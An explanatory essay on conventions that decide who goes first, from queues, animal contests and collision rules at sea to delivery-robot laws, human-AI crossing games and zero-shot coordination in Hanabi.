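A rule can give two people different roles if it refers to a difference they can both see. Under "whoever arrived first goes first", one person steps forward and the other waits, and neither gains by breaking the rule alone. Going by the table, "the taller person goes first" or "the later arrival goes first" would work just as well.

The biologist John Maynard Smith used this idea to explain why animals often settle contests over territory without a fight. Suppose a territory is worth 2 points, losing a fight takes away 4, and each animal is the owner in half its contests. If all animals fight as owners and retreat as intruders, they average 1 point. An animal that always fights gets 2 as an owner, but as an intruder it gains 2 half the time and loses 4 half the time, an average of −1, so it averages 0.5 over both roles. The reverse rule, under which owners retreat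 and intruders take over, is just as stable in the model, and biologists have reported a spider that seems to follow it.

Real owners may differ from intruders in ways besides ownership. Male speckled wood butterflies that hold a patch of sunlight usually beat newcomers. This first looked like a pure ownership rule, but later experiments suggested that the residents may win because they are warmer or more aggressive.

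Sugden applied the same reasoning to human property. He cites, among other examples, an old custom on the Yorkshire coast that let the first person to reach a stretch of beach after high tide collect the driftwood. That person piled the wood above the tide line and put two stones on top, and others left it alone. People can usually see who arrived first, and it is hard to dispute afterwards. The last to arrive is harder to identify, because someone else may still be on the way.

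Even arrival order can be unclear. *If others jump to the queue front, how long I will wait?* (Krawczyk, Gronek et al., 2014) mentions research on queues that split around an obstacle. A newcomer to such a queue has two places to stand, and people in the two branches may disagree about who is next.

### How arbitrary is first come, first served?

With more than two people, some rules work better than others. Suppose four people arrive one minute apart, the counter opens a minute after the last of them arrives, and each takes two minutes to serve. Serving them in order of arrival results in waits of 4, 5, 6 and 7 minutes, while serving them in reverse order results in waits of 10, 7, 4 and 1. The average wait is 5.5 minutes either way, but the longest wait rises from 7 minutes to 10 when the order is reversed.

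In 1962, the mathematician John Kingman proved that first come, first served gives the least variable waits of any rule that ignores how long each person will need at the counter. The average wait is the same under all such rules. Serving the latest arrival first would also let people move ahead by leaving the queue and rejoining it as the newest member.

First come, first served therefore has advantages over other ways of ordering a queue, whereas passing on the left is no better than passing on the right. It also seems fair, because those who have waited longest go first. But it isn't best for every purpose. If one person needs ten minutes and the next needs one, serving them in order of arrival makes them wait an average of five minutes, and swapping them cuts that to 30 seconds. A lottery removes the advantage of camping outside overnight. Appointments let people wait somewhere else,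 but someone has to keep the list.

Need can also override arrival order. *Cutting in Lines Social Norms in Queues* (2016) describes people at airport security asking to go ahead to avoid missing a flight, and a paediatrician in Haifa whose sign asked patients to let urgent cases through. People do not accept such requests in queues for rationed goods or a show with a limited run. This makes sense because whoever lets someone in may lose the chance to buy anything, not just a few minutes.

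People often make an exception when someone asks. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, 60% of people at a photocopier let a stranger go first when the stranger gave no reason. This rose to 94% when the stranger claimed to be in a rush, and to 93% when the stranger said only that they had to make copies. This empty reason helped only when the copying job was small, so people seem to think harder about a request that will inconvenience them more.

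The details of a queue are closer to pure convention. A line can form to the left or right of a counter, and a bag on the floor may or may not count as a person. The rules on holding a place for someone else also vary. In August 1967, Leon Mann's team interviewed 216 of the 10,000 people queuing for tickets at a Melbourne stadium. Some groups took shifts, with one person holding up to four places. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, 39% of those interviewed near the front belonged to such a group, but only 25% thought it acceptable to keep a place for someone. People in the same queue can evidently follow one order of service without agreeing on what someone must do to keep their place.

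In 1992, Bernd Schmitt and colleagues staged intrusions into ticket queues at New York's Grand Central Station. When a stranger cut in just ahead of the last person in a queue, that person objected in 37% of 30 trials. When the intruder acted like a friend of someone already in the queue, 10% objected. Joining a friend looked more legitimate, even though it caused the same delay.

### Who enforces the order

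The best-known experiment on queue intruders was published in 1986 by the psychologist Stanley Milgram and colleagues. Milgram's students had carried it out in 1978 in 129 New York queues, at railway stations, betting shops and other places. PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?* describes how an intruder walked up between the third and fourth person, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here", stepped in and faced forward. The intruder left after a minute, or sooner if somebody objected.

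The researchers varied the number of intruders (one or two) and the number of buffers (zero to two). A buffer was an assistant who already stood in the queue just behind the point of entry and did not react. The researchers used each of the six combinations in at least 20 queues. The table shows how often people in each position objected when there were no buffers.

| Position | One intruder | Two intruders |
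|---|---|---|
| Second person ahead | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Directly ahead | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Directly behind | 36.4% | 86.9% |
| Second person behind | 14.3% | 43.5% |
| Third person behind | 0% | 9.1% |

Across all six combinations, people reacted physically in 10% of the queues, from tapping the intruder on the shoulder to pushing them out. They objected aloud in 21% and only stared or gestured in 15%. Somebody objected in 91% of queues with two intruders and no buffers, but in only 5% of those with one intruder and two buffers.

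An intruder delays everyone further back by the same amount, so delay alone cannot explain why the person directly behind the intruder objects most. People seem to treat objecting as that person's job. The person directly ahead of the intruder loses no time, but objected more often than the second person behind when there was one intruder. This suggests that people also care about the rule itself, although the evidence is only five objections in 22 queues.

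If the person directly behind an intruder lets them in, the people further back usually accept it too. With one intruder, the second person behind objected 14.3% of the time when a real customer stood in between, and 16.7% of the time when a silent assistant stood there as a buffer.

Milgram suggested several reasons for this restraint. People in a queue face the same way, which makes it hard for them to act together, and someone who steps out to challenge an intruder may lose their own place. An argument can also delay everyone more than the intrusion does.

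A calculation from Krawczyk and colleagues shows when restraint becomes expensive. If there are n people ahead, each takes t minutes to serve, and an intruder cuts in ahead every t′ minutes, the expected wait is

n / (1/t − 1/t′)

If ten people are ahead in a queue and each takes two minutes, the wait is 20 minutes without intruders. One intruder every ten minutes raises it to 25, and one every four minutes raises it to 40. If one comes every two minutes, the queue never moves. People can ignore intruders without waiting much longer only if intruders are rare.

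In *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008) asked fans who had waited overnight for places near the stage how they would react to various intruders. According to The Psychologist, the fans expected to be equally upset whether someone pushed in ahead of them or behind them, even though an intruder behind them would not add to their own delay. The researchers suggest that this may partly be self-interest, because any breach could start a scramble in which everyone loses their place. The fans were responding to imagined intruders, though, and many people in Milgram's real queues said nothing.

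### Courtesy between machines

Machines that share a resource often cannot tell which of them arrived first. If two radios transmit on the same channel at once, both messages fail, and there is no obvious reason for either radio to go first. In *Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate*, Danassis and Faltings (2019) propose a rule under which agents that collide sometimes give way. In their game, an agent gets 1 for using a resource alone, 0 for staying out and a negative payoff for a collision.

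Suppose 16 radios share four channels. All of them can observe a signal, such as the time, that cycles through four values, so each cycle has 16 slots, one for each radio. The rule works like this:

1. Each radio starts with a random plan that gives it, for each value of the signal, either a channel or an instruction to stay silent.
2. If radios collide, each gives up that slot with a fixed probability.
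3. A radio with no channel for the current value listens to one at random. If the channel is free, the radio takes that slot from the next cycle on.
4. A radio that has transmitted successfully does not transmit again until the next cycle.

If two radios collide and each gives way with probability one-half, exactly one gives way half the time. Both give way a quarter of the time, which leaves the slot free for another radio to claim. Eventually every radio has its own slot, so the result resembles an appointment book more than a queue.

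A selfish radio can exploit the courteous rule by transmitting until all the others have backed off. To prevent this, Danassis and Faltings add a monitor that allows each agent one successful transmission per cycle and records them. It can punish an agent that exceeds its quota, for example by no longer relaying its messages. They prove that with this monitor, an agent that values future payoffs enough can gain almost nothing by abandoning the rule.

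In simulations with 16 agents and four resources, the courteous agents reached full use of the resources more than 100 times as fast as agents that used general trial-and-error algorithms. They also shared the resources equally. Under one of the other algorithms, the division was as unequal as if four agents had taken everything and the other 12 nothing.

Collisions still lowered payoffs while the agents learned to share. With future payoffs discounted by 1% per step, the courteous agents averaged 15.7 in this setting but −23.0 with 256 agents and 16 resources, where the losses from early collisions outweighed the gains from later successes. The other algorithms did much worse in both cases. People at a counter avoid most of these losses because they can see who was there first, and the person behind an intruder does some of the monitor's work.

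### Robots in human queues

A robot that joins a human queue has to find the end of the line. *A Social Robot that Stands in Line* (Nakauchi and Simmons, 2002) describes a robot that used stereo cameras to locate people and estimate which way they were facing. Its model of a queue was based on personal space, the area around a person that others usually keep out of. People in a queue stand fairly close together and face the same way, whereas people in conversation may stand just as close but face one another. The robot could therefore follow the line to the last person and stop a suitable distance behind them.

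Many robots in public places still have no model of a queue. For *Walking with Robots* (2026), Brown, Pelikan and Broth filmed cleaning robots for six hours in a large European airport. One robot drove up to a café queue and tried to clean between the first person and the next. People moved aside, but the robot stayed where it was, then turned straight towards one of them, which amused the others. It finally went round the queue on the left.

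The robot avoided hitting anyone and was not trying to get served ahead of them. But the way people stand in a queue, including the gaps they leave, shows newcomers where to join and keeps passers-by from skipping the line by accident. A robot that only avoids collisions will treat the gap between two people as free floor. To leave the queue intact, it needs to recognise that they are in the same queue, even if they are strangers.

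In *Where Should I Join?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds such groups from a spoken-style instruction, such as "Join the queue at the coffee stall". The program repeatedly splits the people in view according to the distances between them, then scores the resulting groups against the instruction. This avoids checking every possible group, since ten people can form 1,013 groups of two or more. A second network, trained on 10,000 simulated scenes, predicts where the robot should stand and which way it should face.

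The researchers counted a robot as correctly placed in a queue if it was 0.5 to 1.2 m from the last person and faced within 30 degrees of the queue's direction. In 42 recorded scenes of queues, conversations and audiences, the specialised system chose a valid position and direction 90% of the time. The best general AI model they tested, GPT-5.5 with worked examples, did so 60% of the time. It got the direction right in 91% of cases but the position in only 61%. It also took 49 seconds per answer, while the specialised system took about one.

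Speed matters because someone else may join while the robot is on its way. On a four-legged robot, the system succeeded in four of five trials with a fixed queue and four of five in which another person joined. A version that used GPT-5.5 to choose among possible positions also succeeded four times with the fixed queue, but only twice when the queue grew. Both of those successes were lucky, because the robot's original target was far enough back to be behind the new person.

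Mistakes about who belonged to the group were especially harmful in queues, where the correct place to stand depends on one person, the last in line. In one recorded scene, the program missed a customer who stood twice as far from the next person as the others did. A robot that makes this mistake at the end of a line will stand in front of someone who was there first.

These trials tested whether the robot could find a valid place in the queue, not whether people would let it keep one. A person who joins a queue on an autonomous scooter is there to be served, but a robot sent alone is holding a place for its absent owner. The people in Melbourne did not agree that even a human could do that.

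## Who gives way: ships, cars, delivery robots and people on foot

Two ships on crossing courses have no order of arrival to go by, so sailors decide who goes first by where each ship is relative to the other. This rule is part of the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, which took effect in 1977. NOAA, the US government's ocean agency, prints the regulations alongside the slightly different rules for US inland waters in *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*.

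### Who turns and who holds course

Three rules cover most meetings between ships that are under engine power and can see each other:

- When two ships meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right), so that each passes on the other's port (left) side.
- When their courses cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way and avoids crossing in front. The other ship keeps its course and speed.
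- A ship that overtakes another keeps out of its way.

The head-on rule is a legally binding version of the corridor convention. The crossing rule gives the two ships different roles, since a ship with the other on its starboard side is on the other's port side.

The choice between left and right is arbitrary at sea too. The rules would work just as well in mirror image, but only if all of them were reversed together. Suppose the head-on rule stayed the same and the crossing rule were reversed, so that a ship gave way to traffic on its port side. It would usually turn to port, to pass behind the other ship. If two ships then met almost head-on, one captain might see a crossing and turn to port, while the other saw a head-on meeting and turned to starboard. Both ships would move to the same side and could collide. Under the real rules both would turn to starboard, so the captains' disagreement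 would do no harm.

Some priorities on the water have practical reasons. A ship under engine power gives way to vessels that are sailing, fishing or unable to manoeuvre properly. On some American rivers, a ship going downstream has priority over one going upstream, because the current makes the downstream ship harder to stop.

### When a ship should break the rule

The regulations let a ship deviate from them when necessary to avoid immediate danger, but not just to save time. They also don't excuse a captain who follows every rule but neglects a precaution that the circumstances call for.

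A ship with the right of way must at first hold its course. It may act as soon as the other ship is clearly not giving way as it should. It must act once the two are so close that the other ship could no longer prevent a collision alone.

The ship with right of way must hold its course at first because the other captain plans a turn on the assumption that it will. Suppose the ship with right of way expects the other to give way with probability q. If it holds its course, they collide with probability 1 − q. If it turns, and two simultaneous turns end in a collision with probability r, they collide with probability qr. Turning is safer when q is below 1/(1 + r), which is 0.8 when r = 0.25 and about 0.95 when r = 0.05.

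A ship can therefore break the rule sooner if its turn is unlikely to clash with a late turn by the other. If one ship is heading north and another west, both equally far from the point where their courses cross, the northbound ship has the other on its right and should give way, probably by turning right to pass behind it. If the westbound ship turned left at the same moment, and both turned 90 degrees, they would head for a new collision point. Under the regulations, a ship in the westbound ship's position should avoid turning left if circumstances allow.

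Action to avoid a collision should also be early and obvious. Under the regulations, a change of course or speed should be "large enough to be readily apparent", and ships should avoid a series of small changes. Suppose two ships approach head-on at the same speed and only one of them turns, by 20 degrees. If it turns when they are 4 km apart, they pass about 700 m from each other. If it waits until they are 400 m apart, the gap is about 70 m, even if the ship could turn instantly. An early turn also gives the other captain time to see it and respond.

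An AI agent could use much the same test. It should follow the convention while the other party seems to be following it, and depart from it when continuing would probably cause harm. The departure should still be safe if the other party complies late. It should also be large enough to notice because, as with the robots that signalled a passing side, it has to overcome what the other party already expects.

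### A pedestrian, a vehicle and five language models

On land, people can't always predict from the written rules who will give way. Schwartz and Gronier (2025), in *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival*, cite observations at zebra crossings without traffic lights, where vehicles failed to give way in 34% of cases and pedestrians waited for them to stop before stepping out in another 46%.

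*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned such encounters into a computer game. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, on paths that crossed at right angles. Players could change speed but not direction. In the balanced version, the pedestrian started 15 m from the crossing point at 1.5 m/s and the vehicle 30 m away at 3 m/s, so they would collide if neither changed speed. In other versions, one of them had a lead in position, speed or both.

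Each player started with 50 points and lost some for the time they spent speeding up or slowing down. The first to cross gained 50. If they crashed, both lost their points, and the vehicle's player lost another 100 and the pedestrian's player another 150. The best joint score was therefore a little under 150, and the joint score after a crash was −250.

The researchers recorded 3,456 games between 96 people. Language models respond too slowly to play live, so the researchers picked 6,924 moments from the recordings. From each moment, a model controlled one player for two seconds while the researchers replayed the other's movements. A neural network trained on the human games then estimated the probability of a crash and the probability that the model's player would cross first.

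The five small, fast models tested all coordinated poorly, though larger models might do better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-4-Maverick were more likely than human players to crash, but no more likely to cross first. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite was more likely to do both. GPT-5.4-Mini was less likely to crash but yielded too much. Asking the models to work out the other player's intention before deciding did not reliably help, and telling them to prioritize safety over crossing first made them too cautious.

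### Three principles and a live test

Yang and colleagues then compared the human games that went well with those that went badly, and found three differences.

The researchers called one outcome predictability, meaning that in good games it was clear early on who would cross first. At each moment, the neural network gave a probability p to each of three results (pedestrian first, vehicle first or crash), and the researchers measured the uncertainty as −Σ p log₂ p. This is about 1.58 when all three are equally likely, and 0.57 when one has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. The uncertainty fell quickly in the best games and stayed high until late in games that ended in a crash.

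Value alignment means that one player presses ahead while the other holds back. The researchers gave each player an angle, arctan(r_o/r_s), where r_s grows with the player's own speed and r_o with the other player's average speed. An angle of 0° means complete selfishness and 90° means complete altruism. The two angles add up to less than 90° when both players race and more than 90° when both hold back. In the best games, the sum soon settled near 90°. The sum is only a rough guide, because two players at 45° each also add up to 90°, even though neither has claimed the right to go first.

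Advantage awareness means that both players recognise who is better placed. The researchers measured it by how often the vehicle crossed first from each starting position and speed. Players with a lead usually went first. When neither player had a lead, the vehicle went first more often, presumably because its player had less to lose in a crash.

When the researchers wrote these principles into the models' instructions, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama were less likely than people to crash and about as likely to cross first. For a live test, the researchers trained small networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under four sets of instructions. Twenty-four new people played 18 games with each network, without knowing that all their partners were machines. The table scales the results so that those with the three principles equal 100. The joint score includes the human partner's points, and the row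 for human pairs comes from the earlier games.

| Player | Own score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Told the three principles | 100 | 100 |
| Told to put safety first | 90 | 89 |
| Human pairs | 81 | 70 |
| Told to infer the other's intention | 92 | 66 |
| Basic instructions | about 40 | just over 25 |

The network with the three principles achieved nearly four times the joint score of the one with basic instructions, and 43% more than human pairs. But the safety-first network, which the researchers considered too cautious, also outscored human pairs by about 28%. A player in this game loses little by yielding compared with crashing, and since each game involves only one other person, a player who gives way soon gets across.

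### Do the principles replace a convention?

Any good priority rule achieves outcome predictability and value alignment. "Vehicles first" and "pedestrians first" would satisfy both principles equally well, so a player can't use them to choose between the two rules, but can use advantage awareness. When Yang and colleagues had identical networks play each other, those without advantage awareness consistently scored lower because they had no way to take different roles.

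Advantage awareness is partly practical, because when the nearer player goes first, the other hardly has to slow down. Favouring the vehicle from an equal start is closer to a pure convention. Players could just as easily let the pedestrian go first because the pedestrian has more to lose, as traffic laws commonly require at marked crossings. A network that had learned the game's priority would yield too rarely to pedestrians at a zebra crossing. A designer would therefore have to check that the convention in these principles matches the local one.

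None of the networks trained on the recorded human games did as well as the one that had the principles. The network trained on only the best games did worse than those trained on a wider range, and the researchers think this is because its training games didn't show how players recover from a bad start.

### Taking turns on a one-lane road

Yang and colleagues kept changing participants' partners so that no pair could build up an understanding. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) kept pairs together for ten rounds in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*. Their 300 participants used the internet to drive small robot cars towards each other on a single-lane road. A car that left the road to let the other pass lost 75% of its speed. Faster trips earned more money, up to $1.50 a round.

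Suppose a clear run is worth 3, swerving costs 1 and a crash leaves both drivers with nothing:

| | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **You go straight** | 0 | 3 |
| **You swerve** | 2 | 2 |

Each number is your own payoff. Two drivers who both swerve every time get 2 each per round, while two who take turns swerving average 2.5 each. Turn-taking is also an arbitrary convention, since it doesn't matter who gives way first.

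Some cars braked automatically before a collision, and some steered off the road at the last moment. Half the pairs could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you!" The table shows the percentage of rounds in which drivers gave way as part of taking turns. Each condition had 15 pairs.

| Car | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.3 | 24.7 |
| Automatic braking | 7.3 | 32.0 |
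| Automatic steering | 0 | 0 |
| Braking and steering | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Automatic braking gave drivers time to see what the other was doing but left the decision to them. Automatic steering removed their reason to decide, because the cars swerved by themselves if both drivers went straight. This left drivers no worse off than if they had swerved manually, so the payoff for both going straight rose from 0 to at least 2. Going straight was then never worse than swerving, whatever the other driver did. Most drivers drove fast at each other and let the automatic steering swerve for them.

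When messages were available, drivers also earned more with automatic steering, averaging $0.654 a round compared with $0.558 for manual driving, and had fewer crashes. Judged by money and safety, the steering system was a good substitute for the convention. However, drivers were more satisfied with a partner who had given way to them, which hardly ever happened with automatic steering.

The cars with both systems more clearly caused harm. They braked and then swerved slowly, so two drivers who both went straight lost more time than if they had swerved themselves. Taking turns would have given the best results, but people rarely did it, even with messages.

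In a further test, Shirado and colleagues switched the steering system off after five rounds, and drivers did not give way significantly more often in the next five. The researchers conclude that the effect outlasts the technology, but 15 pairs and five rounds are little evidence of how long it lasts. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar game with 120 pairs, using both robot cars and virtual ones. People who drove the real cars did more for each other, but automatic steering outweighed this effect.

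A driver who always swerves gets a payoff of 2 each round and lets the other driver get 3. Their total is the same as if they took turns, but the split is unequal, which would be unfair if the driver who always swerves were a person. A machine doesn't need an equal share, so always yielding seems like a sensible rule for it.

### Robots that must always yield

Several American states apply this rule to pavement delivery robots. Florida's *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2025) gives them the rights and duties of a pedestrian, except that they must yield to actual pedestrians. Iowa's *Personal Delivery Devices, §321O.4* requires them to yield to all other traffic. Georgia's *Avoiding Collisions; Yielding the Right of Way; Warning of Approach* (2022) also requires them to make a sound within six feet of a person on foot. According to Pittsburgh City Paper, Pennsylvania classes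 them as pedestrians if they yield to people, and allows them to weigh up to 550 pounds and travel at 12 mph on the pavement.

The rule that robots yield to people is a convention, since the opposite rule would also prevent collisions, though people have good reason to dislike it. Either rule works smoothly only if both parties expect it. A person who doesn't know that a robot will stop may step aside just as it stops, leaving both waiting. In a report republished by MyJoyOnline, a Chicago resident said his family had to dodge an approaching robot on a strip meant for walking, so they yielded whether or not the robot would have stopped.

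People who know the rule can exploit it. In the one-lane game, the best reply to a driver who always swerves is to go straight every time. A pedestrian who is sure that a robot will stop can walk in front of it without slowing down, and the robot can't credibly threaten to keep going.

If everyone does this, the robot may hardly move. Suppose people pass at random, at an average rate of λ per second, and the robot needs a gap of τ seconds to cross their path. If nobody makes room, it waits on average

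(e^(λτ) − 1 − λτ) / λ

seconds. With a six-second gap, this is about 4 seconds when ten people pass per minute, 32 seconds when 30 pass, and more than six and a half minutes when 60 pass. If one person in ten let it through, the longest of these waits would fall to under ten seconds. A robot that always yields therefore depends on occasional courtesy from people who owe it none.

Some people are hostile to delivery robots. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a pedestrian sat on an Uber Eats robot during a delivery in March, and that somebody kicked another one over later that month. Such abuse might happen under any priority rule and differs from the calculated queue-jumping that the game predicts, but it does suggest that operators can't count on goodwill.

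### Stopped, but still in the way

The Florida and Iowa laws also forbid robots from interfering unreasonably with pedestrians. A robot that stops in front of someone on a narrow pavement has yielded but is still interfering. At sea, giving way means keeping well clear, so a ship that stopped in the other ship's path would not have given way.

Blocked pavements are a common complaint about delivery robots. On 31 August 2026, a group of robots from the American company Coco clogged a pavement in Chicago. Coco said an error had made several robots change route at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Residents were frustrated by pavement traffic jams, CBS News reported in *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026). According to Popular Science, the city had already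 created a complaints category for such robots, and one alderman had temporarily banned them from his ward. Other complaints are about damage rather than priority. A Serve Robotics robot broke the glass wall of a Chicago bus shelter, as reported in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere*.

A stopped robot can trap people who can't step round it, and is a nuisance to everyone else. Living Streets, a British walking charity, described the problem in *Delivery robots on UK pavements* (2026), a letter to the transport secretary. The robots are programmed to stay on the pavement. A wheelchair user with no dropped kerb (a ramp down to the road) nearby has to stay on it too, and so does a blind person whose guide dog is trained not to step into the road. If there is no room to pass, neither the person nor the robot can get by. The charity adds that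 a white cane or a guide dog can't reliably detect the robots, so some people will not know that a robot has stopped for them.

Living Streets' *Delivery Robots* lists cases of robots affecting disabled people. At the University of Pittsburgh, a robot kept a student from reaching the only dropped kerb, and the university banned the robots. In Los Angeles, a robot crashed into a man with cerebral palsy on his mobility scooter. The list comes from a campaign against the robots and doesn't show how often such incidents happen. The same page says that the largest operator, Starship Technologies, has made over ten million deliveries, but most of them probably never involved a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement, so the total is little help in estimating the risk to wheelchair users there.

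Operators argue that delivery robots replace car and van trips, cut emissions and help businesses meet the demand for home delivery. They also accept that people have priority. Fortune (2025) quotes Burk Chun, a co-founder of Serve Robotics, as saying, "Robots don't have rights to be on sidewalks, people do." Chun also says that people walk differently in each city and that a robot moving to a new city has to learn how people walk there.

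People in Britain disagree about whether that is enough. According to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026), the charity Living Streets called for an outright ban in October, as Deliveroo prepared to introduce Coco's robots in London and four other places. Deliveroo's chief executive, Miki Kuusi, replied that such fears are easy to imagine in theory, but that the robots blend in on real streets. The charity cited a YouGov poll in which 60% of people said the robots should not be on pavements, although its campaign page, *My pavements are not for sale*, gives the figure as half. About four in five thought the robots could cause problems for blind and disabled people.

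An 1835 law bans carriages from pavements, and Living Streets says nobody has established whether a delivery robot counts as one. A minister told Parliament in July that the existing robots operate in partnership with local authorities. Living Streets' letter describes an exception in Sheffield, where the council's electoral manager found a robot hub by accident in a scout hut used as a polling station. The government plans formal trials to study the robots' effect on vulnerable pedestrians, and has promised a public consultation before it makes any permanent rules.

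Besides checking whether robots stop, those trials could test a rule like one that ships follow. The collision regulations forbid a vessel to cross a narrow channel if it would impede another that can safely navigate only inside the channel. A wheelchair user who cannot get down to the road is similarly confined to the pavement. Under a similar rule, a robot would wait at a wide spot until the narrow stretch ahead was clear, and would back out if somebody came in from the other end. Deliveries would take longer, so customers would wait instead of wheelchair users.

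## Hanabi: playing with a stranger without shared conventions

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players need conventions about what their signals mean, whereas most conventions on roads and pavements settle where each party goes. Partners who read a signal differently can lose the game. Researchers use Hanabi to study how an agent should play with a new partner whose conventions it doesn't know.

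### Why players read more into a hint

Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The 50 cards come in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The players work together to build a stack of each colour, from 1 up to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. The team loses a life when someone plays a card that doesn't fit, and the third such mistake ends the game with a score of 0. Otherwise the team scores one point for each card in the stacks, up to 25.

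*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calculates that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to identify both the colour and the number of all 25 cards the team needs to play, so players give hints extra meanings. If someone points out a single card as green, for example, many players also take the hint to mean "play it now".

Experienced players also use a move called the finesse. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo play in that order. The white 1 is on the table, nobody has played a red card, and Cleo holds a red 2. Ada tells Cleo that the card is a 2. Ben sees that Cleo will probably take it for the white 2 and play it, which would be a mistake unless somebody plays the red 1 first. He concludes that Ada must have seen the red 1 in his hand, and plays his newest card without a hint about it. Ada's hint uses one token and gets two cards played. Playing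 the newest card is partly arbitrary, since the group could have agreed on the oldest.

Agents trained by self-play also invent such codes, and separate training runs can settle on different ones, just as they can settle on different sides of the road.

### Strangers trained by the same program

Researchers measure the problem with cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate training runs. In *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with SAD, a leading self-play method, varying the starting values and size of the network. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 when paired with one another. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

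Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with a separately trained partner at the first meeting, with no time to learn about the partner. Hu and colleagues imagine several designers who must build agents that will meet in unforeseeable situations. The designers may agree beforehand on a training method, but not on what any particular signal will mean.

### The lever game

Suppose two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they receive a reward of 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they receive nothing. The levers have no labels or positions that the players share.

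A player who wants one of the nine levers that pay 1 cannot tell which of them the other player will choose. If both pick among the nine at random, they match one time in nine and average 0.11. Both can identify the tenth lever by its payoff, so if both reason this way, they choose it and get 0.9. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never settle on the tenth lever, because two agents that train together can always coordinate on one of the levers that pay 1.

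The nine levers are symmetrical, meaning that swapping their labels leaves the game unchanged. Hanabi's five colours are symmetrical in the same way and can be rearranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. The numbers aren't symmetrical, because a 1 has to be played before a 2.

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, scrambles these symmetries during training:

1. The designer lists the game's symmetries.
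2. At the start of each practice game, the program draws one at random for each player. Cards that look red to one player may look blue to the other.
3. The agents play and receive their reward as usual, and the program draws again for the next game.

Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the average score when the players follow the policies π₁ and π₂. Other-Play instead maximises

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

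where φ is a randomly drawn symmetry and E_φ is the average over all of them. Suppose two agents start using a red hint to mean "play your newest card" and a blue hint to mean "play your oldest". After scrambling, one agent hints red, the other sees a blue hint and plays the wrong card. The literal content survives, since both still know which cards share a colour. In the lever game, two copies that favour "lever 4" now match only one time in nine, while the lever that pays 0.9 is the same for both.

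Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play with and without an extra training task, in which the agent predicts whether its own cards are playable.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting the cards played before a third mistake. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their starting values, so a good cross-play score does not guarantee success with people.

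*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examined whether cross-play between runs of one program is too easy a test, since separate designers would each write their own program. It compared several versions of Other-Play whose code differed in its details and found no meaningful extra loss, though only in one game, Yokai.

### Ties that scrambling leaves

Scrambling the colours cannot remove every arbitrary convention. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Scrambling doesn't affect this convention because it is the same for every colour, but a stranger would have no reason to guess it.

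Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues proved in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) that Other-Play can have several best solutions that are incompatible with each other. In their example, two players choose between two identical levers twice, gaining 1 for a match and losing 1 for a mismatch. They see each other's first choice before making the second. They can only choose at random in the first round, so they match half the time. After a match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and either rule guarantees a second match. After a mismatch, they choose at random again. If both players follow the same rule, their total score averages 0.5. If one repeats and the other switches, every first-round match is followed by a mismatch, and their total score averages −0.5.

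Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties may explain much of the gap between 23.93 and 15.32 in the table. They also found a remedy that is optimal in theory. Each designer trains many agents, ranks them with the same scoring function and keeps the top one. The function can be a neural network with random weights, as long as everyone uses the same weights. But as the researchers point out, sharing those weights is also an arbitrary convention, so the remedy requires the kind of agreement it was meant to avoid. They would prefer designers to share only general ideas, such as a preference for repeating what has worked, which is the role Lewis gave to precedent.

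### Taking hints literally

Off-belief learning removes arbitrary meanings by changing how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Hu, Lerer and colleagues train an agent to choose its best action as if everyone had acted at random so far but will play well from now on. A player who hints at random is as likely to point out a useless green card as a playable one, so a green hint shows only that the card is green. Hints are still worth giving because the partner will use the literal information well.

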